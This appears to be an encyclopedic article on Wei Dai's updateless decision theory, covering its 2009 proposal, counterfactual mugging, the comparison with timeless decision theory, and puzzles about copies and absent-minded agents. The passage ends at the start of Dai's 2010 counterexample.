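# Wei Dai's updateless decision theory

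## The proposal of August 2009

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a rule for making choices that Wei Dai proposed on 13 August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Under most theories of rational choice, an agent that learns something updates its probabilities and then picks the act that looks best by the new ones. An agent following UDT instead keeps its original probabilities and chooses the response to what it has learned that does best by them. The two procedures usually lead to the same act, but can lead to different ones when someone can predict the agent or when copies of it exist. UDT grew out of puzzles about such cases.

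### Newcomb's problem

The standard puzzle about prediction is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. Omega, an imaginary, truthful being that predicts choices with near-perfect accuracy, sets two boxes in front of you. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Omega put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Omega has already made its prediction, and the contents will not change.

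Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal effects. Your choice can't cause money to appear in the box, so let p be your probability that the million is already there, whichever act you choose. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes. Omega predicted this and left the million out, so the agent gets $1,000.

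Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected outcome, given that you do it. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so an EDT agent takes one box and gets the million. But suppose a gene causes both a taste for cigarettes and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking would then be evidence that you have the gene, so on the usual reading an EDT agent abstains, even though abstaining does not lower its risk of cancer. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, thought this "even crazier" than losing the million. Defenders of EDT answer that an agent who can feel its own craving already has this evidence, whether or not it smokes.

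Agents of both kinds normally act on updated probabilities. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before an observation. The agent updates by revising its prior using Bayes' rule. In the simplest case, it assigns zero probability to every possibility the observation rules out and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.

Yudkowsky, who had started LessWrong that February, had a rival theory called timeless decision theory (TDT). A TDT agent updates on what it observes, then chooses as if it were setting the output of the computation it is running, wherever that computation runs. Omega's prediction depends on the same computation, so the agent takes one box. Yudkowsky had not yet published the theory, and Dai began his post by remarking that there was little hope of seeing it soon. He instead offered a synthesis of ideas from the forum and some of his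 own. Yudkowsky published a summary of TDT's "ingredients" six days later and his full paper, *Timeless Decision Theory*, in 2010.

### Copied minds and many universes

Dai started from a question about probability rather than from Newcomb's problem. Much of his earlier work was in cryptography (the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* includes the Crypto++ software library and b-money, a 1998 scheme for digital cash), but on 20 September 1997 he sent this question to the Extropians mailing list. You take a sleeping pill, and an experimenter flips a fair coin. On heads, the experimenter makes an exact duplicate of you and wakes both of you in identical rooms; on tails, you wake alone. What is the probability that you are the clone, and what is the probability that the coin landed heads? What is the probability of heads once you learn that you are not the clone?

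Dai saw two sets of answers. If the coin keeps its probability of 1/2, the heads half divides evenly between original and clone, which gives 1/4 for being the clone, and 1/3 for heads on learning that you are the original. If the three possible wakers are instead equally likely, the answers are 1/3 for being the clone, 2/3 for heads, and 1/2 for heads on learning that you are the original. Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: copying related probability question*, chose the first set, arguing that waking up had supplied no new information about the coin. Two days later, Dai (1997), in a message under the same title, agreed with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the puzzle was closely related to the Doomsday argument, which infers from one's own place in the sequence of human births that the species may not last long. Such reasoning from one's own existence as an observer is called anthropic reasoning.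 It needs a "reference class", the set of observers among whom you count yourself a random member, and nobody had a good rule for picking one.

In January 1998 Dai (1998), in *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*, invited people to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. The physicist Max Tegmark had proposed a version in which every mathematical structure is physically real. The idea complicates decisions as well as probabilities. The effects of a choice are ordinarily defined as the events that would not have happened without it. Dai objected that April that this definition fails if everything possible exists, because there is no alternative totality in which you chose differently. Bostrom (1998), in *Re: predictions*, asked in reply why there could not be one. Dai gave his own answer eleven years later, in the comments under the UDT post: "What could consequences be, except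 logical consequences, if all mathematical structures exist?"

Between those dates he found a way to do without the reference class. In *no need for anthropic reasoning*, a message sent to the everything-list on 15 February, Dai (2001) imagined an oracle without feelings, built to answer questions so as to maximise some measure of social welfare. It simulates all possible worlds, finds every instance of itself facing the present question, and computes what would follow if all those instances gave each possible answer. Then it gives the answer with the best result. Dai argued that people could do the same. If you are offered a bet on a coin that has been tossed, you know that indistinguishable instances of you exist in heads-worlds and in tails-worlds. You can compare what happens if all of them accept with what happens if all of them refuse, without asking how probable it is that the coin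 landed heads. He told a sceptic on the list that anthropic reasoning cannot exist apart from a decision theory, because nothing constrains a belief that never affects your actions.

That message already contained most of UDT, including the idea that the agent does not update on its observations. Dai later remembered thinking of it as "a really alien way of reasoning" that probably nobody would be able to practise. The message left open what makes something an instance of you, and how to treat things, such as Omega's forecast, that depend on your choice but are not copies of you.

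Dai's aims are clearest in *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012), which has ten entries. Sleeping Beauty, a close relative of the 1997 cloning puzzle, comes first, and Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma are ninth and tenth. The entries in between include indexical uncertainty (uncertainty about who, where or when you are), how to decide if all possible worlds exist, what a decision is, and how to describe an agent that cares about the world outside it and not just its sensory inputs. Dai told a commenter that his interest was mostly philosophical, and that he had not been interested in AI when he wrote the 1997 post.

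### The algorithm

By 2009 Dai was framing the question in terms of AI. In his setup, you are the decision algorithm of an AI. You have your own source code S and a string of bits X, which holds all your memories and sensory data, and you must return a string Y, which is your decision. The question is what S should be.

Dai asked what follows from S returning Y on input X rather than another string Z. If a program P calls S as a subroutine with input X, it receives Y, and you can trace the difference through the rest of P's run. Dai called these the computational consequences of the choice. The choice also has logical consequences. Another program may never call S but use a subroutine S′ that always gives the same output as S on the same input. Your choice then determines what happens in that program too. The relation can also be looser, as when S′ returns only the first bit of S's output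 or agrees with S on only some inputs.

The proposal treats the physical universe as another program, with S running somewhere inside it. Later writers call this a world program. Since the agent does not know which program its universe is, S contains a list of possible programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on. Each has an execution history, which is a complete record of its run, with E1 for P1, E2 for P2 and so on. The agent's preferences are a utility function U on the whole list of histories ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩.

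When S receives X, it goes through the possible outputs one at a time. For each Y it forms a probability distribution P_Y over lists of histories, meaning how likely it is that the programs run in such and such a way if S returns Y on X. It then computes

Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩)

where the sum runs over all lists of histories, and returns the Y for which the total is highest.

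In this formula, P_Y covers what the agent cannot work out about how known programs will run, and U includes its uncertainty about which program is the real world. In the simple case where the agent cares about each program independently, U is a weighted sum with a fixed weight for each program. These weights are the prior, and the procedure never changes them. The agent uses X only to identify which calls to S it is now answering.

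The 2009 algorithm picks one output for the one input it has received. In February 2010 Dai revised it to choose a policy, which maps every possible input to an output. The two versions are now called UDT1 and UDT1.1.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

Dai wrote in a comment that, in Newcomb's problem, S would see that the world program calls it twice, once inside Omega's simulation and once for real. Written in the style of his other examples, the program might look like this.

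```
def P():
    if S("boxes") == "one":      # Omega's simulation
        opaque = 1000000
    else:
        opaque = 0
    if S("boxes") == "one":      # the real choice
        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + 1000
```

Both calls to S have the same input, so they return the same output. If S returns "one", the program returns $1,000,000. If S returns "both", it returns $1,000. CDT agents take both boxes because, with the million already in place, doing so yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. The program can't return $1,001,000, because the two calls would have to return different outputs.

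The distribution P_Y matters when Omega is fallible. Suppose the agent judges that Omega's prediction will match its output with probability 0.99, whichever output it gives. Returning "one" is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Returning "both" is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000.

S is a fixed program and its output is a mathematical fact, so it may seem odd to say that S chooses. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), a later LessWrong post that builds on UDT, considers such a case, in which a deterministic world function calls a deterministic agent function. The agent does not yet know its own output, and produces it by working out what would follow from each possible output.

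### The urn

Dai uses an urn example to explain how an agent that never updates can learn. An urn holds 5 red and 5 white balls, which are drawn one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the AI states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score is the base-2 logarithm of that probability if the ball is red, and the base-2 logarithm of one minus that probability if it is white. The world program takes an argument n that fixes the order of the draw, and the AI's goal is to maximize its average score over all 10! orders. At each draw, the program calls S with the colours drawn so far.

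On the first call the list is empty, half of all orders begin with red, and the best prediction is 5/10. Now suppose that S receives the input "red" and must return some number q. Half of the orders start with a white ball. In those runs the program never calls S with the input "red", so q cannot affect their score and S can ignore them. Of all the orders, 2/9 go red, red and 5/18 go red, white. The part of the average that depends on q is therefore

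(2/9) log q + (5/18) log(1 − q)

and this is largest at q = 4/9. A Bayesian would have struck out the orders that start with white, doubled the weights of the rest to get 4/9 and 5/9, and predicted 4/9. Doubling both weights does not move the maximum, so the UDT agent gets the Bayesian's answer with its original weights.

Dai printed a sample run in which the colours were red, red, white, white, red, red, red, white, white, white. The predictions were 0.5, 0.444, 0.375, 0.429, 0.5, 0.4, 0.25 and then 0 three times, each the fraction of the remaining balls that were red. The total score was −7.977, the base-2 logarithm of 1/252, where 252 is the number of different colour sequences the urn can produce. S could find these predictions by deduction. Dai pointed out that it could also find them by brute force, trying a great many random functions from histories to predictions and keeping the one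 with the best average score.

The agreement with Bayes depends on a condition that Dai stated. S may ignore a run only if that run never calls S with the present input and is logically independent of what S would return for that input. The urn meets both requirements. But a run that never shows the agent X can still depend on its answer to X, for instance because Omega has predicted that answer. The weights of such runs then affect which choice is best, and an agent that ignored them would choose differently.

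### What Dai left open

In the comments, Yudkowsky credited Dai with finding a reflectively consistent algorithm, one whose user would not want to replace it with another. Dai declined the compliment, saying the proposal had "huge gaps that need to be filled".

Dai did not specify how to compute P_Y, but assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the distribution. How to assign probabilities to facts that already follow from what you know, such as the output of a program whose code you have, was an open problem. He was not sure that maximising expected utility was the right way to handle such uncertainty, and called this part of the proposal a placeholder. The gap is large, because the whole difficulty of Newcomb's problem lies in judging whether Omega's prediction depends on S, and that is left to the subroutine. A commenter suggested avoiding this with world programs that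 mark the prediction explicitly, as a call to an oracle guaranteed to return the agent's future output. Dai replied that an AI that met Omega in real life would find no such label, and that whoever supplies it may already have done most of the AI's work. The same could be said of the program above, where the two calls to S are explicit. A real agent would have to discover them in code that doesn't mark them clearly, and by Rice's theorem no general method can decide such questions about arbitrary programs. Dai accepted this, but argued that the agent would then have to use methods that are sometimes wrong, and so would need a theory of mathematical uncertainty.

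The other gap Dai named is U, which represents the agent's preferences over execution histories. People care about other people and what happens to them, not about execution histories. Someone has to translate their preferences faithfully into U before the AI's optimal choice is optimal for anyone else. Dai also suggested that Tegmark's multiverse should be the default setting for decision theory, since nobody can rule it out. That makes the translation harder, because the agent would then need preferences over all of mathematics.

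### The name

Dai's post, as first published, does not contain the word "updateless". Yudkowsky used it in the comments, at first in quotation marks. On 19 August he referred to Vladimir Nesov and Dai and "their updateless decision theory". Soon afterwards he used the phrase "Nesov-Dai updateless decision theory" in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009). Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, had been arguing for months that an agent should choose its whole strategy without updating, and had devised a coin-toss puzzle to show why. Dai credited Nesov with solving that puzzle without an update, and himself with understanding the idea and restating it more clearly.

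## Counterfactual mugging and the break with timeless decision theory

Nesov posed his coin-toss puzzle in March 2009, in a LessWrong post called *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100. You know that Omega is honest and that you will never meet it again.

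Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After you update on tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth nothing. The agent wants the same thing in both calculations, and only the probabilities differ.

If you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 to a third party if you refused. Refusing would then cost more than paying, so even a CDT agent would pay. Nesov ruled this out by having you learn of the game only after the toss, so that nothing protects your $100 except "your ritual of cognition". He also stipulated that the coin is deterministic. Even if quantum mechanics splits the world into many branches, the coin lands tails in almost all of them, so few other versions of you collect $10,000.

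One commenter proposed a more everyday version. A company sells a hundred lottery tickets at $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. When only two are left and the prize is still unclaimed, your neighbour Bob buys one for you while you are out, and it loses. Bob asks for his $100 back. One person answered that you should pay, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. Others pointed out that you have a friendship with Bob to look after and may want him to do such favours again. Nesov's puzzle involves no friendship, and its payoff depends on a forecast of whether you would pay, which played no part in Bob's decision to buy the ticket.

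### How UDT comes to pay

The mugging is the first worked example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai swapped heads and tails. With Nesov's labels restored and the names shortened, his world program is:

```
def P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "tails":
        if S("tails") == "pay":
            balance -= 100
    if coin == "heads":
        if Omega_Predict(S, "tails") == "pay":
            balance += 10000
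```

Dai assumed that the agent's utility equals its balance in dollars, so the agent wants the highest average balance over the two runs. On heads, the program never calls S with the input "tails", but that run contains Omega_Predict, whose result depends on what S returns for "tails". S therefore has to count both runs, each at its original weight of one half. In the urn example, S could ignore runs that never gave it the current input, because its answer to that input did not affect them.

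If Omega never errs, an agent that would pay ends up with $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. An agent that would refuse ends up with $100 either way. The difference is $4,950, the figure Nesov gives.

Dai allowed for an imperfect Omega. He wrote that S should pay if doing so makes a prediction of payment more likely "by a sufficiently large margin". Let a be the probability that Omega predicts payment if S pays, and b the probability that it predicts payment if S refuses. Paying changes the average balance by 5,000a − 50 dollars, and refusing changes it by 5,000b. Paying is therefore better when a − b is greater than 0.01, which means that it raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point. If Omega is equally reliable about payers and refusers, it only needs to be right more than 50.5% of the time.

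Omega's accuracy alone does not justify paying. Suppose 99 people in 100 would pay, and Omega guesses "pay" every time. It is right 99% of the time, but a and b are both 1, and the agent should keep its $100 because Omega would award the prize on heads anyway.

### Why timeless decision theory refuses

TDT also treats a choice as the output of a computation that may run in several places. Yudkowsky explained the idea in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* with two identical calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. You could inspect every part of both machines and still not know what they will display, but once you see 56,088 on one, you know what the other shows. Yudkowsky concluded that a causal diagram needs a separate node for the calculation's result, with both displays downstream of it.

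A TDT agent puts its own decision into the diagram in the same way. Its act and any accurate prediction of that act are downstream of a single node representing the output of its computation. To evaluate an option, the agent sets the node to that option and recalculates everything downstream, leaving the rest of its knowledge about the world unchanged.

This method can make an agent pay for a benefit it has already received. Yudkowsky's example in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* is Parfit's Hitchhiker. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver who is very good at reading people will take it to town only if he expects it to pay him $100 on arrival. CDT and EDT agents would see no reason to pay once in town, so the driver foresees this and leaves them in the desert. A TDT agent in town also knows that it is safe, but its rescue depends on the driver's prediction,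 and so on its own output. When it sets the output to "refuse", it calculates that the driver would have left it behind, so it pays.

Counterfactual mugging depends on a coin flip that no one's decision affects. The TDT agent starts with equal weights on heads and tails, then drops the heads world when it learns that the coin landed tails. It next works out what would follow from setting its output to "pay" and to "refuse". Its choice still determines what Omega would predict, but on tails Omega gives it nothing whatever the prediction, so it compares −$100 with $0 and refuses. The UDT agent also links its output to Omega's prediction, but it pays because it never drops the heads world, where a prediction that it would pay earns it $10,000.

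| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Parfit's Hitchhiker, once in town | Counterfactual mugging, on tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | takes both boxes | refuses | refuses |
| EDT | takes one box | refuses | refuses |
| TDT | takes one box | pays | refuses |
| UDT | takes one box | pays | pays |

Yudkowsky knew about this gap before Dai's post appeared. On 20 July 2009, he listed the mugging, with stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, in a post titled *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*. He was sure that "yes" was the only reflectively consistent answer, because an agent that expected many such offers would rewrite itself to accept them. But he had no general theory that gave this answer. He wanted to decide as if he did not know how the coin had landed, and then to carry out that decision while knowing. He could describe this informally but had no algorithm for it.

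### Yudkowsky's reply, and the question of credit

When Dai published an algorithm that pays in counterfactual mugging, Yudkowsky at first missed this and commented that he still did not know how to handle the problem, which was outside the class that TDT covered. Dai pointed him to the passage saying that the agent does not update, which Yudkowsky said he had skipped because of lack of sleep. He then thought there might be an argument that anyone who expects to face counterfactual muggings must adopt UDT, since paying is the reflectively consistent behaviour in that case and Dai's simple-looking algorithm produces it. Much the same argument, which now counted against TDT, had led Yudkowsky to TDT in the first place.

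Yudkowsky was not comfortable with the result, calling it "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards". He was troubled by its effect on ordinary inference. Suppose a fair coin is flipped. On tails, you wake in a red room. On heads, one copy of you wakes in a red room and a googolplex of copies wake in green ones. If you see red and regard yourself as a random one of the copies, you should be almost certain of tails, because so few of the copies on heads see red. A UDT agent would bet as though the chance of tails were still one half. Yudkowsky could not say what such an agent believed. On 19 August he wrote only that Nesov and Dai "may have solved" one of TDT's open problems.

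Dai credited Nesov with the no-update solution, but Nesov thought there was little new in it. He described it as ordinary maximisation of expected value, applied to a whole strategy rather than to one decision at a time. He had deliberately made the mugging sound like the opposite of "play to win".

Yudkowsky had first attributed the puzzle to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*. Dai could not find it there, and Yudkowsky corrected his July post. Drescher then explained in the discussion that the book has a similar case, a version of Newcomb's problem with two simulations. The agent finds the large box empty, and Drescher argued that it should still give up the $1,000. He also held that an agent should use the original probabilities of the coin toss in general, even in mundane decisions. He preferred Nesov's version because it needs only one simulation and Omega tells the agent how the coin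 landed. Another commenter had noticed the same rule with a colleague about four months before Nesov posted it, but they had not written it up properly because it did not address logical uncertainty and so did not seem central.

### A being that rewards refusers

In an early objection to *Counterfactual Mugging*, a commenter imagined No-mega, a being as honest as Omega and as good at predicting. No-mega asks for nothing and gives you $10,000 if you would have refused Omega. The commenter asked why you should prepare for Omega rather than for No-mega.

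As another commenter saw, a UDT agent can't dismiss No-mega on the grounds that Omega is in front of it and No-mega is not, because that amounts to updating on having met Omega. In No-mega's world the agent never hears Omega's request, but its payment there depends on how it would respond to that request. UDT counts the heads world for the same reason, so it has to count No-mega's world too.

If the prior gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega, a policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is better only when p is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.33. Someone who thinks the two are equally likely should refuse, because No-mega pays refusers every time, while Omega pays payers only half the time.

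UDT therefore recommends paying only under some priors, though this does not make it inconsistent. Nesov's story mentions only Omega, which in effect sets p to zero. Outside the story, one can imagine another being that gives $10,000 to people who would have paid Omega. If it is as likely as No-mega, the two cancel and only Omega's offer affects the decision. Assuming they are equally likely seems reasonable when there is no evidence about any of these beings, but that assumption does not come from UDT. The same difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem, since some other being might reward people who take both boxes.

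Yudkowsky replied that it matters which choice No-mega predicts. Hearing Omega's request when you know about No-mega is a different input from hearing it when you don't, and a policy can respond differently to each. He would collect from No-mega only if it predicted what he would do when he knew about No-mega.

Other commenters proposed versions with higher stakes. In one, Omega would have explained how to build a friendly artificial intelligence if the coin had landed heads, but it landed tails, and Omega asks you to murder 15 people. Some said they would do it. One objected that if you seem to face such a choice, you are more likely to have gone mad than to have met Omega. Another called that a dodge and asked what you should do if you are sane. The objection is relevant for a UDT agent, because the worlds in which it is deluded share the same input and so count when it chooses a policy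 for that input.

### Can a good policy recommend a bad act?

Nothing so far shows that paying is rational once the coin has landed tails. One commenter argued for paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads. Omega tells you that it would have given you $10,000, but it simulated you on tails and you refused to pay. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and to be that sort of person you have to pay when the coin lands tails.

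A critic can accept that it is good to be that sort of person and still call the payment irrational. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes this objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which discusses FDT, a related theory that MIRI researchers published later. He notes that decision theorists commonly accept that you would be better off irrational in some situations. In his main example, a blackmailer will ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. FDT tells you to refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave people alone if they expect a refusal. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because you are already being blackmailed and not being blackmailed "isn't on the table".

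Schwarz's objection applies at least as well to counterfactual mugging, which he does not discuss. A blackmailer who predicts reliably seldom threatens people who would refuse, so an agent with a policy of refusing rarely suffers for it. But an agent with a policy of paying Omega loses $100 half the time, however good Omega's predictions are.

Yudkowsky's usual test of a decision theory is whether its followers end up richer. Schwarz answers that this depends on whom you count. Suppose Omega plays once with each of 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers, and the coin lands each way half the time. The payers gain $4,950,000 in total and the refusers gain nothing. But among those Omega asks for money, every refuser ends up $100 ahead of every payer. Schwarz allows that the first count makes sense for an engineer choosing a rule for an agent to use throughout its life. Even then, he adds, the best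 rule depends on the environment, since someone might set out to punish agents for using FDT. No-mega is a punisher of this kind.

Defenders of paying can appeal to reflective consistency. If an agent that expects muggings would rewrite itself to pay, then it would discard a theory that tells it to refuse. That is a serious defect in a theory meant for an AI that can edit its own code. But this argument supports less than full UDT, because the agent judges the rewrite by its old theory. Yudkowsky noticed this limit in the case of CDT. A CDT agent that rewrites itself at 7 a.m. will arrange to respond well to predictions based on its code after 7 a.m., but it will ignore predictions based on its earlier code, since the rewrite can't causally affect those. Similarly, a TDT agent would arrange to pay on future coin tosses. But if it first hears of the game when it learns that the coin landed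 tails, it already knows the result and has nothing to gain, by its own standards, from starting to pay.

A resolution made early enough would avoid this problem. Nesov's story rules out a contract about this particular game, but you could have resolved years ago to do whatever you would have promised to do if you had thought of it in time. That resolution covers Omega's request, and you can keep it while admitting that paying does you no good now. In a discussion of Newcomb's problem, Schwarz agrees that you should commit to taking one box if you can do so before the prediction. But he says that such a commitment turns your future self into an automaton that carries out a plan instead of making a decision. If so, your paying on tails shows only that the earlier resolution was rational.

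That description does not fit UDT very well. S receives the information that the coin landed tails, works out what follows from each reply, and picks one, rather than returning a stored answer of "pay". Whether this counts as a rational decision depends on whether a rational agent may give weight to a world it knows is not actual. Schwarz says that neither side in the blackmail case can prove its judgement from neutral premises, and that seems right here too.

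Schwarz has another way to get the behaviour that FDT's supporters want: change what the agent cares about. A CDT agent with enough pride will defy a blackmailer, one that cares about its twin will cooperate with it, and one with a sense of fairness would pay Bob for the lottery ticket. Such an agent would still lose out in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. Yudkowsky and Dai were thinking about programs whose code others might read or simulate, and accurate prediction is much less far-fetched for those.

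FDT's supporters have also defended it in philosophy journals. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, present a case in which they say the best action is causally dominated, meaning that some other action has better effects whatever the state of the world. People were still debating FDT on LessWrong in August 2025, when a post titled *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* defended it.

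Some of the disagreement may be about what exists. Drescher remarked that giving up the money is easier to justify if the coin is quantum and every outcome happens in some branch of the world, because then someone does receive the prize. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, one contributor writes that ignoring ordinary evidence in this way "fits very well with Platonism or Modal Realism". Platonists hold that mathematical objects exist, and modal realists hold that all possible worlds are as real as ours. Dai's starting point, that every possible universe exists, is close to both. On such a view, when you give up $100, someone very like you receives $10,000.

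Nesov's deterministic coin was meant to remove the comfort of thinking that the heads world is real, and for a person who believes in only one world it does. But Dai's formula requires only that the agent's preferences give the heads world some weight, whether or not that world is real, and that the weight stay the same after Omega reports tails. An agent that cares about both worlds in this way should pay. If someone stops caring about the heads world on learning that the coin landed tails, UDT gives them no reason to pay.

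## Choosing without knowing which copy you are

In counterfactual mugging, you know how the coin landed and that Omega is asking you for money. In other problems, you could know everything about the world except which of several identical people you are, or whether today is Monday or Tuesday. This is called indexical uncertainty, and the standard example is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. Halfers say that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because she always knew that she would wake. Thirders say 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads.

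A UDT agent can act without settling this or assigning a probability to today being Monday. It receives the same input at every awakening, so it gives the same output each time. For each possible output, it works out what would happen over the whole heads run and the whole tails run, weights each run by one half, and picks the output with the best result.

### The absent-minded driver

A driver's route has two junctions that look the same, X and then Y. Turning off at X pays 0, turning off at Y pays 4, and driving past both pays 1. At a junction, he can't remember whether he has already passed one. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, by the economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), introduced this case and describes a conflict between two principles. The first is to keep to a plan unless you learn something new or your tastes change. The second is to maximise your expected payoff given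 what you now believe.

Suppose first that the driver can't randomise. Always continuing pays 1 and always turning off pays 0, so he plans to continue. But when he reaches a junction, he thinks he is equally likely to be at X or Y, so turning off seems to be worth 0.5 × 4, or 2. He will reason the same way at X, so he will turn off there and get nothing.

Now let him continue with probability p at each junction. He reaches Y and turns off there with probability p(1 − p), and he passes both junctions with probability p². The plan is worth

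4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Dai's version of the problem supplies S with a random string at each junction. S finds that the average payoff is highest if it returns "exit" for a third of the possible strings.

A driver who thinks about where he is may get a different answer. He always passes X, and he reaches Y on a fraction p of his drives, so the probability that he is at X is 1/(1 + p). From X he can expect 4p − 3p², and from Y he can expect 4 − 3p. The average of these, weighted by the probability of being at each junction, is

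(8p − 6p²)/(1 + p)

which is highest at p ≈ 0.53. A driver who continues with that probability earns about 1.28 per drive instead of 1.33. The average misleads him because every drive that pays anything passes two junctions and so counts twice, while a drive that ends at X counts once. This understates the cost of turning off too early. If he instead holds his probability of being at X fixed while he reconsiders p, the only plan he will not want to change is to continue with probability 4/9, which earns even less, about 1.19.

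Counting by junction is right for some purposes. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) describes a passenger in a car that turns off with probability 1/2 at each junction. At the start, the chance that the car will pass both junctions is 1/4. At a junction the passenger puts it at 1/3, though he has learned nothing he did not expect. Suppose someone offers him a $30 ticket at each junction that pays $100 if the car passes both. Always buying gains him $5 on average, since he ends up with one losing ticket half the time, two losing tickets a quarter of the time, and two winning tickets a quarter of the time. Counting by junction suits his bets because they pay once per junction, whereas the driver is paid once per drive.

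Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agreed that the driver has different things to consider at the start and at a junction, but denied that this leads to inconsistency. In their view, he controls only what he does at the junction where he is, and must take his behaviour at the other one as given. Suppose he expects to continue there with probability 2/3. He is then at X with probability 0.6. Turning off has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 4, or 1.6, and continuing has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from 2/3. If he expected to continue with any other probability, he would want to depart from it.

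This method amounts to causal reasoning with thirder beliefs about location. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines more generally whether a CDT agent with the right beliefs about its location could arrive at the policy that looks best beforehand. Another way to avoid the paradox is to change the beliefs. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argues that the paradox depends on the thirder answer to Sleeping Beauty and disappears for halfers. A halfer divides the weight of each drive among its junctions, so no drive counts twice.

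In September 2009, Dai asked why professional decision theorists had not simply told the driver to remember or recompute his plan and carry it out. Their method still needed a probability of being at X. In some problems, several choices satisfied the method but only one was the best plan, and if the driver could not randomise, no choice satisfied it. Dai guessed that the simple answer might have been too obvious to publish or too alien for human beings, or that the theorists had not been thinking about an AI that can rewrite itself.

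A commenter later objected that the three had never abandoned the plan. *The Forgetful Passenger* does report the conclusion of their main paper as "one should do what one planned to do". Dai replied that this covers a driver who made a plan at the start, but that the three leave a driver who didn't with "some hard thinking to do". A UDT agent would work out the plan when it reached the junction. The remaining disagreement is therefore narrow, and everyone involved recommends 2/3 in this case.

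Piccione and Rubinstein doubted that the driver controls only one junction. They asked why he should treat a change of mind as a single event when he may soon face identical circumstances. UDT is consistent with their objection, since one output determines what he does at both junctions. The driver arrives at 0.53 only if he counts by junction and also assumes that one choice settles both.

### Green rooms and red rooms

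Yudkowsky found the same kind of conflict in a case with twenty copies. An unknown binary digit of pi serves as the coin, though the calculation would be the same with an ordinary coin. On heads, 18 copies of you wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. On tails, 2 wake in green rooms and 18 in red. You wake in a green room. Nine times as many copies see green on heads as on tails, so if you update on the colour, you should be 90% sure of heads.

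The experimenter then asks every copy in a green room whether to give $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room. He will do it only if they all say yes. You care about all the copies equally. On heads, a yes brings them $18 − $6 = $12 in total. On tails it brings $2 − $54 = −$52. Before the experiment, a policy of saying yes is worth

0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20

but a copy that has updated on its green room calculates

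0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = $5.60

and says yes. A UDT agent keeps the weights at one half and refuses. Yudkowsky concluded that an agent which updates on this kind of evidence would rewrite itself to stop doing so. The conflict does not depend on caring about one's copies. If a yes creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails, an agent that cares only about paperclips values the bet at −1 paperclip beforehand and +0.6 after updating. A commenter also found a version that involves no anthropic reasoning.

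As with the driver, the number of copies enters the calculation twice. It raises the probability of heads to 90%, and each of the 18 green-room copies then treats the whole $12 as the result of its own answer. Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky, who at first disliked the idea, that the copies should share responsibility, so that each counts an eighteenth of the outcome on heads and half of it on tails. A copy that has updated then values a yes at 0.9 × $12/18 − 0.1 × $52/2, or −$2, and refuses.

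He was not happy with giving up anthropic evidence either. Without it, he saw no clear reason to reject the idea that you are a Boltzmann brain, formed by chance out of disordered matter, with false memories. UDT can guide your choice without settling whether you should believe this. A brain that dissolves in a moment has no time to affect anything, so only your longer-lived instances affect which policy is best.

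### Dai's counterexample to his own theory

In both of these cases, every copy that has to choose receives the same input. In February 2010 Dai described a simple problem in which the copies receive different inputs, and found that his 2009 algorithm did not reliably solve it. Omega has copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and picks A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they pick differently and nothing if they pick the same.

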